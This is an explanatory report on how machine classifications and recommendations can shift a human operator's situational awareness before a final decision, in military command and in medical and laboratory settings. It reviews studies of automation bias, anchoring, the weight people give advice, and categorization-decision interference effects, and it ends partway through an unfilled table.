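# How machine decision support can change a person's situational awareness before the final decision, and what this means for command and control

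## Situational awareness, decision support and command: the terms

Decision support is the use of a machine to filter, classify or recommend while a person keeps the authority to decide. In air defence, for example, an operator at a radar console sees an unknown aircraft descending towards a ship. Its pilot has not answered the radio. While the operator is still trying to identify the aircraft, a machine labels its track (the moving mark that stands for a detected object) as hostile. The operator now has about a minute to advise the commander whether to fire.

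The operator can still advise against firing, and the commander can still refuse to fire. But the machine's label arrived while the operator was forming a view of the aircraft, so it may have changed that view before the question of firing came up.

### What the operator has in mind

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, use the term situational awareness (or situation awareness) for a person's grasp of what is going on. Most of them start from Mica Endsley's definition, which the US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes level by level.

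Perception is noticing what is there, such as an aircraft's track, height, speed and heading, and its failure to answer a radio call. Comprehension is understanding what those things mean together. A silent, descending aircraft could be starting an attack, or it could be an airliner approaching a coastal airport with its radio on the wrong frequency. Projection is anticipating what will happen next, such as where the aircraft will be in a minute.

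A mistake in perception usually leads to mistakes at the other levels. An operator who misreads a climb as a descent will go on to misjudge what the pilot is doing. But an operator can also read every number on the screen correctly and still mistake an airliner for an attacker. This second kind of error is important here because the label "hostile" gives the radar readings a meaning without changing any of them.

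There are good reasons to give operators decision support. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, named attention and working memory as critical limits on how much of a situation a person can take in. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe a simulation in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles. With 16, their performance and situational awareness fell significantly. An operator's situational awareness may therefore be poor even when no decision support has influenced it.

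*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examines 14 systematic reviews, all of which refer to Endsley's definition, but it also records long-running complaints that the concept has no agreed boundaries and that the three levels are too neat. In one rival account, expectations guide what a person looks for, and what the person finds then updates the expectations. If that is right, an early label also affects where the operator looks next. Another rival account places awareness in the whole system of people, tools and displays, which makes it slightly odd to ask what the machine did to the *person's* awareness. The three levels are still useful for studying advice because they make it possible to say which part of the operator's awareness changed.

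"Interim awareness" is what a person takes the situation to be after the first information arrives and before the final decision. The term is a working label, not the name of an established scale. An interim judgement is an answer that reports part of this awareness, such as "this aircraft is hostile". It reports only part because an operator might give the same answer whether nearly certain or barely leaning that way.

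The final decision is separate from awareness. Whether to fire depends on what the aircraft is, but also on the rules in force, who else is nearby and how bad each kind of error would be. Two operators with the same belief about the aircraft can give opposite advice, so a change in advice, or the lack of one, does not prove whether awareness changed.

Some changes in the operator's situational awareness are justified. If the machine uses a sensor whose data the operator cannot see, its label "hostile" is evidence that the operator ought to take into account. A change is a distortion only if it moves the operator's assessment away from what the available evidence supports, and telling a distortion from a justified change takes some arithmetic with probabilities.

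### What the machine contributes

"Decision support" covers several functions, and they reach the operator's picture at different places.

| What the machine does | In the scene | Where it first touches the operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters information | Hides tracks that look routine, or moves this one to the top of a list | Perception |
| Classifies an object | Puts "hostile" beside the track | Comprehension |
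| Predicts an event | Draws the expected path and the time until the ship is in range | Projection |
| Recommends an action | Displays "engage" | The final decision |

A recommendation about action can also change comprehension, because an operator who sees "engage" can infer that the machine has classed the aircraft as hostile. The effect of filtering is probably the hardest to notice, because nothing on the screen shows that a track has been hidden.

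Cummings and colleagues use an older division of the same process, from work by Raja Parasuraman and others: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For a task that matched missiles to missions, Cummings and colleagues compare a display that gave operators detailed, lightly filtered information with a more graphical one in which a search algorithm narrowed the options. In preliminary results, military users generally agreed that the detailed display required too much work, but they felt that the graphical one left out detail they needed to understand the problem completely. Some of the information a designer removes to reduce the operator's workload is information the operator could have used to check the machine.

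How much control a person has over the decision also varies. Cummings and colleagues describe two modes of the Patriot air-defence missile system. In one, an operator must approve each launch. In the other, which is automatic, the operator has about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision. They link the automatic mode to friendly-fire losses in 2003. The operator can stop a launch in either mode, but has little time to form an independent view in the automatic one.

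Some researchers and designers present such a system as a "machine teammate", a partner in the task rather than a tool. The National Academies expect AI in this role to share status and anticipate what the human partner needs. The term describes how people arrange the work and does not imply that the machine understands the situation as a person would.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. An operator may act on wrong advice, such as a "hostile" label on an airliner, despite contrary evidence on the screen. An operator may also miss something because the machine did not flag it, such as an attacker that appears without a label. Cummings and colleagues see automation bias in the 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, where an airliner crew kept relying on their flight computer when its guidance had become confusing and flew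 into a mountain.

Anchoring occurs when an early value pulls later estimates towards it. Suppose the machine displays "90 per cent hostile". An operator who would have said 50 per cent from the radar alone starts at 90, adjusts downwards for the nearby airport, and stops at 75. If the machine's figure carried little information, the adjustment was too small.

Automation bias and anchoring can produce the same answer on the same trial, but they are different claims. Automation bias concerns the source of the advice, and predicts that "hostile" from a machine will influence the operator more than the machine's track record warrants, and perhaps more than the same word from an equally reliable colleague. Anchoring concerns order and starting points, and can occur without a machine or any trust in one. To separate the two, an experimenter has to vary both who gives the advice and when it arrives.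 Comparing only "machine advice first" with "no advice" cannot separate them. It also cannot distinguish either one from sensible use of a good adviser unless the experimenter knows how reliable the advice was.

### Command and the shared picture

The operator in the scene works inside a larger organisation. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines command and control as a designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over forces to accomplish a mission. It separately defines the command and control system as the people, procedures, facilities, equipment and communications that the commander needs to do this. The US Air Force's doctrine publication *Command and Control* (2025) combines the two, treating the commander, the method of delegating authority, the process that turns decisions into action and the supporting systems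 as elements of one function. The rest of this report uses "command and control" in that broad sense.

The same doctrine sets out a decision cycle in which the commander understands, visualises, decides and directs. In this cycle, understanding means knowledge to which somebody has already applied judgement. The label "hostile" is such a judgement, so it enters at the start of the cycle, two steps before anyone decides. According to the doctrine, the purpose of any such cycle is to make decisions with advantageous speed, which is a reason not to stop and rebuild a judgement from the raw data.

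Military vocabulary partly separates the judgement from the decision. The dictionary defines combat identification as the process of characterising a detected object accurately enough to support a decision on whether to engage it. Under this definition, identifying an aircraft and choosing to shoot at it are separate steps, even if one person does both within a minute.

The operator's conclusion can then reach other people through the common operating picture. The dictionary calls this the "common operational picture" and describes it as a single identical display of relevant information that more than one command shares, so that they can plan together and achieve situational awareness at every level. Once an aircraft is marked "hostile" on that display, an officer elsewhere sees a hostile aircraft. The officer does not see that the classification came from a machine, or that the operator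 half-doubted it, unless somebody has recorded those facts.

Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) argue in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* that shared awareness takes more than shared information, because people and machines can attend to different parts of the same material or read the same part differently. The National Academies distinguish *team* awareness, the degree to which every member has the awareness that his or her own job requires, from *shared* awareness, the degree to which members hold the same awareness where their jobs overlap. Members of a staff could all agree about the aircraft and still be wrong, so agreement across a command is weak evidence that its understanding of the situation is correct.

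### How researchers measure awareness

Researchers cannot observe an operator's situational awareness directly. The best-supported way to measure it is to interrupt the task and ask questions. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation, asks the operator what is present, what it means and what will happen next, and then checks the answers against the actual state of the simulation. *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness in a flight simulator* describes one example. The researchers froze a simulated flight at six set points, for no more than five minutes each time, and asked 38 written questions in batches of four to eight. Participants turned to the right to write so that they could not see the flight displays, and their score was the number of correct answers.

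Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as current best practice, with reservations. In one meta-analysis they review, it detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used it as intended. Both figures depend on the assumption that the expected differences were real. Evidence on its reliability is thin and mixed. Reviewers also disagree about whether the pauses disturb the task. One review found no harm to performance or workload in any of 11 studies, while others warn that the pauses may alter awareness.

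That last concern is especially serious for interim awareness. An operator who must answer "What is this aircraft?" has to settle a question that he or she might have left open, so asking it can change the awareness being measured. Asking while the task runs avoids the freeze but not this problem. It also seems to be less sensitive. The best-known version, the Situation Present Assessment Method, had a sensitivity of 64 per cent, and six of 15 studies found that it hurt performance or added to workload.

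Self-ratings, in which participants score their own awareness on a scale after the task, are easier to collect. Most of the studies that Moens and colleagues cover found no significant correlation between the most popular scale and the question-based methods. The ratings appear to follow confidence and workload, and people who did well tend to rate their awareness higher regardless of their actual awareness. This makes self-ratings nearly unusable for studying machine advice. A firm "hostile" label on the screen could make an operator more confident but less accurate, and the self-rating would go up.

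Researchers can also infer awareness from behaviour, such as errors, response times or the final choice, but awareness and performance are different things. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between them. This is enough to show that awareness matters, but the association is too weak to use one as a measure of the other. An operator may hold fire because the rules require it, while firmly believing the aircraft is hostile, or because they have correctly judged it to be an airliner, and the recorded action is the same in both cases. Eye-tracking provides evidence from nearer the moment of assessment, but it mostly captures perception. It can show that the operator looked at the altitude, but not how they interpreted it.

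Experiments on machine advice often also measure trust. A person can trust a machine and still reject its answer on a given trial, or follow it without much trust because there is no time to do anything else. Researchers therefore need separate evidence for a person's trust, a change in their answer and a change in their situational awareness.

### The question

Does keeping the final decision human also keep the judgement behind it independent? A judgement is independent, roughly, if the person weighs the machine's output as one piece of evidence and could still reach a different answer if the rest of the evidence pointed that way. The machine can still influence an independent judgement, since an operator who ignores a good sensor is making a mistake.

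The study closest to this question is *Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (2020), an online experiment that used faces in place of aircraft. In the machine-assisted trials, the screen showed a suggested answer to the first question, which participants had to acknowledge before continuing. According to the report, this exchange may prime a person towards an action or work through automation bias, but the research is preliminary and further work is needed before anyone draws conclusions.

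## How a recommendation changes a person's picture before the decision

The word "hostile" beside a track can change the operator's view of the aircraft in several ways, some of which do not require the operator to trust the machine. Before the label appears, the machine has selected which tracks to display. The label then draws the operator's eye and may become the operator's starting estimate. The operator may then interpret the remaining evidence in light of the label, or stop looking for evidence sooner. These influences overlap, and most experiments record only the final answer, so it is often hard to tell which influence produced it.

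Research on the problem began in aviation. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) credit Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka with introducing the concept of automation bias, and adopt the division into omission and commission errors from Skitka's later work. A pilot who misses a fault because no warning light came on makes an omission error, and a pilot who acts on a false warning makes a commission error. The two terms classify errors by their outcome and do not explain how the crew came to believe what it did.

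### What is on the screen, and where the operator looks

An operator cannot assess a track that the machine has hidden, and may spend time on a false one. Cummings and colleagues describe how Patriot radars working close to other Patriot batteries could put non-existent targets on an operator's screen. In their view, the short veto period in automatic mode left operators too little time to sort out these false tracks and also tell friend from foe.

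Few experiments isolate the effect of filtering. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) comes close. It compared diagnoses in time-critical medical events under three conditions: no AI support, an AI synthesis of the patient's information, and the synthesis plus a recommendation. The synthesis alone made no significant difference to accuracy, but participants did better with the synthesis and recommendation than with no support. These results are mildly reassuring about letting a machine organise information, though the experiment tested only one kind of synthesis. Average accuracy could also stay the same while people's picture of the situation changed, if the synthesis helped in some cases and misled in others.

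There is better evidence that a mark on the screen steers attention. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, asked 163 people to look for a rotated letter T among rotated Ls, against visual noise that imitated breast tissue in a mammogram. A third of the trials contained a T. One group saw no marks. The other two groups saw a red circle around one letter on every trial that contained a T. The circle was around the T on 75 per cent of those trials in one group and on 25 per cent in the other. Nobody told the participants how accurate the circles were.

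People with the more reliable circles found 78 per cent of the targets, compared with 63 per cent for people with no circles. But when one of these circles surrounded the wrong letter, they found only 42 per cent of the Ts elsewhere on the display. People with the unreliable circles found 62 per cent of the Ts that the circle missed. Participants had evidently learned how far to rely on the circles, and justified reliance on the more reliable ones made them miss more targets when those circles were wrong. More generally, the National Academies note that trust in an AI system affects how people allocate attention and therefore their awareness. If the machine's labels are usually right, a label on one track could make the radar operator more likely to miss a second aircraft that is attacking but unlabelled.

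Whether to call this distortion is debatable. Looking mainly where a good cue points is a sensible use of limited time, and the people with reliable circles did better overall. But when the circle was wrong, many of them believed that the display held no target when it did. Timing also matters. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found that people searching mammograms missed fewer targets overall if they searched before the machine's marks appeared, with no increase in false alarms.

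### The label as a starting estimate

Rosbach and colleagues looked for anchoring among 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants first worked unaided, then saw the same images with an AI estimate after a two-week break. In each round they judged half the images under a ten-second countdown.

A common measure of how far advice pulls an estimate is the weight of advice:

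weight of advice = (final estimate − own estimate) ÷ (advice − own estimate)

If a pathologist's own estimate is 20 per cent, the AI displays 40 and the final estimate is 30, the weight on the AI's estimate is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts the final estimate from the pathologist's earlier estimate and the AI's. The weights were 0.55 for the pathologist's earlier estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

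They call this anchoring, but a sensible person would also put a positive weight on useful advice. If the advice is about as good as your own estimate and independent of it, you should move roughly halfway towards it, a benchmark they mention. The participants also became more accurate. Their average error fell from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.29 to 12.23 with it. A better sign of distortion is that participants still moved towards the AI's estimates when those estimates were poor, though less strongly, but a pathologist who could not tell a poor estimate from a good one could not have avoided this.

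Whether the percentage is above or below 25 matters clinically. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, a pathologist whose earlier estimate was on the correct side of 25 switched to the wrong side, matching the AI. In 29, the pathologist switched from the wrong side to the correct one. No group made both estimates without the AI, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two looks at a difficult image. Participants' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale.

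*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a starker result from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The experimenters had written the suggestions, making the first ten correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers. The fall was smaller among very experienced readers, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the readers some reason to rely on the system, so part of the fall may reflect a reasonable inference from a misleading sample.

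### Reading the remaining evidence, and stopping

Once the label is on the screen, the operator still has to interpret the aircraft's height, speed and silence. One way to test whether the label affects that interpretation is to show it before the other evidence in some trials and after it in others. Sound reasoning from the same evidence should give the same answer in either order, so a difference suggests that something besides the evidence is affecting the answer.

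*First Impressions* (2026) applied this test to consumer ratings. Participants saw an AI summary of a product and user reviews, in one order or the other. When the summary came first, their ratings more closely followed the direction of what they had read, with a regression coefficient of 0.250 for attitude and 0.221 for intention to buy. In an exploratory analysis that separated the two sources, the summary had more influence when it came before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had the same influence in either position.

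That last detail fits poorly with the idea that people read later evidence in the light of the machine's output. If the summary had biased their reading of the reviews, the reviews should have counted for less when they came second. A strong starting estimate explains the result at least as well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that order matters, but only weak evidence of biased reading. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge criminal defendants and gave them advice, supposedly from an AI system, either before or after they had judged. Incorrect advice affected the judgements, but this result does not show whether anyone read the case details differently.

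A recommendation can also counter biased reading. People who form an early impression from little information may look for evidence that supports it. According to *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a conflicting recommendation often challenged participants' initial decisions in a way the synthesis alone may not have.

The last way a recommendation can change a person's picture is by leading them to stop searching too soon. Moher and colleagues describe earlier work by Moher in which a conspicuous but irrelevant object made people give up sooner on displays with no target and miss more targets on displays that had them. They also describe an experiment by Drew and others in which observers looked at less of the display when it had computer marks like those on medical images, although their response times did not show the pattern expected of early quitting.

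Even an operator who completes a visual search can settle on an answer too soon, when the right one is "unidentified". In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. When money was at stake, the figures were 39 and 7 per cent. Good advice is a proper reason to stop saying "I don't know", but the effect occurred even when the advice was wrong, although participants may have had no way of knowing that it was.

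### When moving towards the machine is correct

None of these results cleanly separates distortion from sound updating. An invented example shows what separating them requires. Suppose the operator's own evidence makes the aircraft 70 per cent likely to be hostile, or odds of 7 to 3. The machine then labels it hostile. The machine is right 80 per cent of the time for both attackers and airliners, and its errors are unrelated to the operator's. The label is therefore four times as likely to appear on an attacker (80 per cent) as on an airliner (20 per cent), so the operator should multiply the odds by four, which gives 28 to 3, or about 90 per cent. This 20-point move towards the machine's label is sound updating.

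Now suppose that the machine has no sensor of its own and only re-reads the height, speed and radio silence that the operator has already fully taken into account. The label adds no information, so the correct estimate is still 70 per cent. An operator who goes to 90 has counted the same evidence twice, and the extra 20 points are distortion. The machine may still be right 80 per cent of the time, so the operator cannot detect the mistake from its track record and has to know what the label is based on. Many real systems probably fall between the two cases, because a machine can extract more information than a person from the same radar return.

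*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of double counting among professionals. In the study, 227 radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays with or without an AI system's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The instructions explained that the AI used only the X-ray, which the radiologists could also see. Judged against the combined opinion of five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participants. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3 per cent, but did not improve their accuracy on average. They did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was uncertain.

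To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two readings:

log of final odds = *b* × (log of the evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log of the odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who reasoned correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count the AI's evidence only for what it added to their own reading. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, and the radiologists treated the AI's reading as independent of theirs, overlooking the overlap. They also gave the AI too little weight.

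Overlooking the overlap can even lead a person to revise an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 per cent of patients have a condition and the AI gives this patient a 30 per cent chance of having it. Taken alone, the AI's figure is a reason to worry more than usual. But a radiologist who has already noticed the same shadow and put the chance at 50 per cent might do better to lower that estimate. In the experiment, when the AI's figure was between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists on average raised their estimates where correct reasoning would have lowered them.

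In the aircraft example, an operator who starts at 70 per cent and applies the average weights from that model ends at about 75 per cent.

| What the machine's label is based on | Correct belief | Belief if the operator treats the label as wholly new | Belief with the radiologists' average weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent evidence | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Evidence the operator has already used in full | 70% | 90% | 75% |

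The same habit makes the operator too cautious in one case and too trusting in the other. These weights are averages from one medical task, and the radiologists varied considerably; 48 per cent of them did better with the AI than without it. The "correct" diagnosis was a panel's opinion rather than proof of disease.

People may also be most receptive to machines that add the least to their own judgment. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) reports experiments in which 901 participants estimated ages and predicted reoffending or dating preferences, with advice from machines that were equally accurate but made errors on different cases. Participants were more likely to accept opposing advice from a machine that failed on the cases people find hard. A machine that failed where people usually succeed had more influence overall, but only because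 it disagreed with them more often. When a machine makes the same mistakes as its operator, its agreement is weak evidence that the operator is right, yet the operator may find it especially convincing.

### Why the final decision can hide the change

If the rules require 95 per cent certainty before anyone advises firing, an operator who is 70 per cent certain will advise holding fire, and so will one who is 90 per cent certain. Someone who compared only their advice would conclude that the machine had made no difference, even if it had changed an operator's certainty.

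Then the aircraft turns towards the ship. Suppose that an attacker is three times as likely as an airliner to make this turn. The operator at 70 per cent moves from odds of 7 to 3 to odds of 21 to 3, or 87.5 per cent, and still advises holding fire. The operator at 90 per cent moves from odds of 28 to 3 to odds of 84 to 3, or 96.6 per cent, and advises firing. In the record of events, the turn will look like the cause of the advice to fire, although both operators saw it. If the label was based only on evidence the operators already had, that advice is a mistake that began before the aircraft turned. But the operator who discounted the label has the wrong picture if it was independent evidence.

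Average performance can hide a change too. In the letter-search experiment, a group that found more targets overall was much worse at finding the ones the circle missed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) is designed around this problem. It assigned 290 people to five interfaces, from no AI to a plain recommendation to a display of evidence without one, and asked them to judge whether a theme was present. It scored them on two measures from signal detection theory. With *H* as the share of real cases a person detects, *F* as the share of false alarms, and *Z* as the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, the measures are:

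sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

criterion = −0.5 × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity is the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. The criterion measures how readily a person says "yes", with lower values meaning more readily. Suppose an unaided operator calls 80 per cent of attackers and 20 per cent of airliners hostile. With a machine, the same operator calls 90 per cent of attackers and 34 per cent of airliners hostile. Sensitivity is almost unchanged, at about 1.7. If half of the aircraft are attackers, overall accuracy falls only from 80 per cent to 78. But the criterion drops from 0 to −0.43, and the operator now mistakes about a third of the airliners for attackers, up from a fifth.

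### The interim shift

To catch a change before the final decision, an experimenter can ask for the interim judgement and compare two rates:

interim shift = how often people say "hostile" when the machine says "hostile" − how often people say "hostile" without a machine

If people call 60 per cent of aircraft hostile on their own and 75 per cent when the machine has already called them hostile, the interim shift is 15 percentage points. This shift is useful because it is measured before the choice of action, but it is not enough to show distortion. People could produce the same shift by making sensible use of an independent sensor or by counting the same evidence twice. To tell which, an experimenter needs to know how reliable the machine is and how much of its evidence the person has already used.

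The two rates also have to come from comparable aircraft. Suppose half of all aircraft are attackers, and unaided people call 80 per cent of attackers and 20 per cent of airliners hostile, so they say "hostile" 50 per cent of the time. A machine that is right 80 per cent of the time, and whose errors are independent of theirs, labels the same aircraft. Of those it labels hostile, 80 per cent are attackers. People who never look at the machine will call about 68 per cent of these aircraft hostile (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The formula then gives an interim shift of 18 points, even though the machine influenced nobody. Experimenters can avoid this by using the same aircraft in both conditions or by assigning the labels at random.

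A yes-or-no answer can also miss a change in confidence, since an operator who goes from 70 to 90 per cent sure may say "hostile" both times. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) avoided this by asking for probabilities. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information a person receives.) In each of 160 rounds, 377 US residents looked at a photograph of a face and gave the probability that the person was over 21. An on-screen assistant then recommended "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. Across 60,252 pairs of answers from before and after the recommendation, beliefs moved an average of 7 percentage points towards it.

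Participants barely changed their estimates when the assistant confirmed a firm belief, and changed them most when it contradicted one. Under standard probability updating, people would change their estimates less when they are nearly certain and more when they are near 50 per cent. A label from an independent machine that is right 80 per cent of the time should take a person from 50 to 80 per cent, but from 5 per cent to only about 17. The observed pattern was the same whether or not participants had information about the AI's accuracy, and it suggests that people do not treat a recommendation as a measured amount of evidence. But as Kovach and colleagues acknowledge, there was no single correct change for participants without that information, so we cannot tell how much of the 7 points was sound updating and how much was distortion. Participants also stated a belief before the assistant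 gave its recommendation, whereas an operator who sees the label first has no earlier estimate to return to.

### Ignoring good advice

A person who changes their assessment only slightly after a recommendation may seem to be exercising independent judgement when they are really failing to use good information. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people moved only about 30 per cent of the way towards outside advice on average, well short of the halfway benchmark. The radiologists made the same error when they gave the AI little weight. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, some participants made the wrong decision despite receiving a correct recommendation.

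*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants answered first and could then revise their answer if the AI disagreed. They knew that the AI was 85 per cent accurate. A treatment aimed at concerns about personal image made them follow the AI 4.5 percentage points less often, and their performance fell by 2.7 points, to 78.2 per cent. If the AI was as accurate on the rejected cases as it was overall, the answers participants kept in place of the AI's must have been right only about 25 per cent of the time, because that is 60 points below the AI's accuracy and 4.5 per cent of 60 is 2.7. However, the AI's accuracy on those cases may have been different. Some participants may also have believed the AI and rejected its answer anyway.

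People can at least partly tell good advice from bad. In one condition of *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants saw advice only when the AI contradicted their own judgement. They kept a correct answer against wrong advice in 83.85 per cent of cases, but also kept a wrong answer against correct advice in 40.83 per cent.

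## The laboratory task: name the category, then choose the action

Asking people for an interim judgement may affect what they do next. Psychologists have studied this since 2000 with a game about faces. On some trials people say which of two groups a face belongs to and then choose how to treat it, and on others they only choose how to treat it. If stating the group makes no difference, people should treat the faces the same way on both kinds of trial.

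James Townsend and three colleagues introduced this categorization-decision task in *Exploring the relations between categorization and decision making* (2000). In *Interference effects of categorization on decision making*, Wang and Busemeyer (2016) give real-world examples, such as a doctor who classifies a biopsy before choosing a treatment, or a military operator who classifies someone as an enemy or not before deciding whether to attack. They also added trials in which the computer states the group and the person only chooses the action. Those trials are the closest match to a machine that labels a track "hostile".

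### How the game works

Townsend and colleagues used 34 faces, some narrow and some wide. The computer assigned narrow faces to the "bad guy" group on 60 per cent of trials and to the "good guy" group on the rest, and did the reverse for wide faces. Participants could easily tell the two shapes apart, but the shape was only weak evidence of the group. They then chose to "attack" or "withdraw". Attacking a bad guy brought a reward on 70 per cent of trials and a penalty on the rest, and so did withdrawing from a good guy.

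Participants practised for six blocks, answering both questions about every face and learning after each one whether they had been right. In two further blocks, they answered both questions on some trials, only the first on others, and only the second on the rest.

Later experiments kept the cover story, in which NASA has sent the participant to the planet Meboo. The Adoks there tend to have round faces and be friendly, while the Lorks tend to have narrow faces and be hostile. The instructions described these tendencies in words, without percentages, and offered a choice between being "friendly" and being "defensive", which the researchers report as "withdraw" and "attack". A participant who was friendly to a hostile Adok read "You were mugged", a situation quite different from firing a missile.

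Some experiments swapped the roles of the narrow and wide faces, so the terms "mostly-bad" and "mostly-good" are clearer. Attacking a mostly-bad face is rewarded with probability 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.54, and withdrawing from it with probability 0.46. To get the most reward, a participant should therefore attack every mostly-bad face and withdraw from every mostly-good one. Classifying the face first should not change this, because the participant's classification comes from the same face and adds no information about which action will be rewarded.

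### The law of total probability

Every time people classify a face, they call it either good or bad. Their total attack rate is therefore the sum of two parts:

P(attack) = P(good) × P(attack after "good") + P(bad) × P(attack after "bad")

This is the law of total probability. On trials with both questions it holds automatically, because it only adds up the cases. The test is whether the same total also predicts how often people attack when nobody asks them to classify. The gap between the two is the interference effect:

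interference effect = attack rate with no category stated − total attack rate with a category stated

Townsend and colleagues checked each of their 138 participants separately. A statistically significant gap appeared in 38 people for narrow faces and 34 for wide ones, about a quarter in each case. Chance alone would produce about seven.

Their report gave the test results but not the attack rates. Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2009), in *Empirical comparison of Markov and quantum models of decision making*, therefore ran the task again with 26 students. When these students classified mostly-bad faces first, they called 19 per cent of them good and attacked 43 per cent of those. They called the other 81 per cent bad and attacked 64 per cent of those. The total is:

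0.19 × 0.43 + 0.81 × 0.64 = 0.60

When the same students only had to choose an action, they attacked 69 per cent of mostly-bad faces. The interference effect was therefore 0.09, or 9 percentage points, and 20 of the 26 students differed in this direction. There was almost no effect for mostly-good faces, which the students attacked 38 per cent of the time after classifying them and 39 per cent of the time without classifying them.

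The figure of 69 per cent is also odd because, if people who only choose an action still classify the face silently, their attack rate should fall between 43 and 64 per cent, depending on how often they classify it as "bad". A different rate of classification therefore cannot explain the gap, and this drew theorists of quantum probability to the task.

### Whether classifying caused the gap

The order of the trials in 2009 makes the result less certain. The trials with two questions filled the first six blocks, and the action-only trials all came in the seventh and last. Busemeyer and colleagues found no systematic change in people's choices over the first six blocks, so ordinary learning is an unlikely explanation. But the last block also had a different format, with one question per trial and shorter feedback.

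A second result makes this more worrying. On half of the trials in the first six blocks, the students chose an action before they classified the face. They had not yet reported a category, so if reporting a category was what held them back, their attack rate should have been close to 69 per cent. Pooled over all trials, it was 60 per cent, almost the same as the 59 per cent when they classified first.

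Busemeyer and colleagues follow Townsend's view that people classify mentally first, whatever order the screen imposes. This is plausible, since these students knew they would be asked about the group. But the result would look the same if something about the last block had raised the attack rate and classification had no effect.

Other experiments make the timing explanation less likely. Townsend's participants met all three kinds of trial in the same final blocks. In their second experiment, Wang and Busemeyer alternated two-question and one-question blocks and got similar results when they pooled the early and late blocks. Neither design controls for the extra time people have on a two-question trial. That would require a pause of the same length with no classification.

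Wang and Busemeyer's first experiment repeated the comparison with 169 undergraduates and much less practice. Some of them always put a given type of face in the same category, so we can't tell how they would have acted after choosing the other category. Among the rest, the attack rate for mostly-bad faces was 59 per cent without classification and 55 per cent with it, an effect of 4 points. For mostly-good faces the effect was 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero. Across the first and second experiments combined (455 people), the average effect for mostly-bad faces was 3.5 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.8 to 5.3.

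So the effect seems to be real but less than half as large as the 2009 figure. The odd result also weakened. In the second experiment, people attacked 60 per cent of mostly-bad faces without classifying them and 61 per cent after calling them bad, so the 60 per cent could now be a weighted average of the attack rates after "bad" and "good" classifications. But people would have to silently call about 96 per cent of these faces bad, and they called only 76 per cent bad when asked.

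The effect varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for mostly-bad faces in the first experiment. Much of this is noise, because each person's attack rate comes from only 17 trials. Even if everyone really attacked 60 per cent of the time under both conditions, chance would give the differences a standard deviation of about 17 points. But noise does not seem to explain all the variation. For mostly-good faces, where the average effect was nearly zero, 33 people had differences of a size that chance alone should have produced in only about 17. Classifying may have made some of them more ready to attack and others less.

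### When the computer states the category

The second experiment had 286 students. In some trials, they saw a face and were then told its group before choosing an action. The computer always disclosed the group it had actually assigned. These trials were randomly mixed with action-only trials in the same block, which avoids the timing problem of 2009. Students had five seconds to answer.

This kind of label helps a person choose an action in a way that their own classification does not. Without it, attacking a mostly-bad face is rewarded 54 per cent of the time. That rises to 70 per cent when the computer labels the face "bad" and falls to 30 per cent when it labels the face "good".

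The third experiment, with another 266 students, varied how often the better action was rewarded. The rate was 60 per cent of trials for one group and 80 per cent for the other. The three experiments had 721 participants in total. The table gives attack rates for the two experiments that included labels. A positive effect means that people attacked more when no category was stated.

| Reward for the better action | Type of face | Action only | Told "bad" | Told "good" | Effect of being told | Effect of classifying |
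| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
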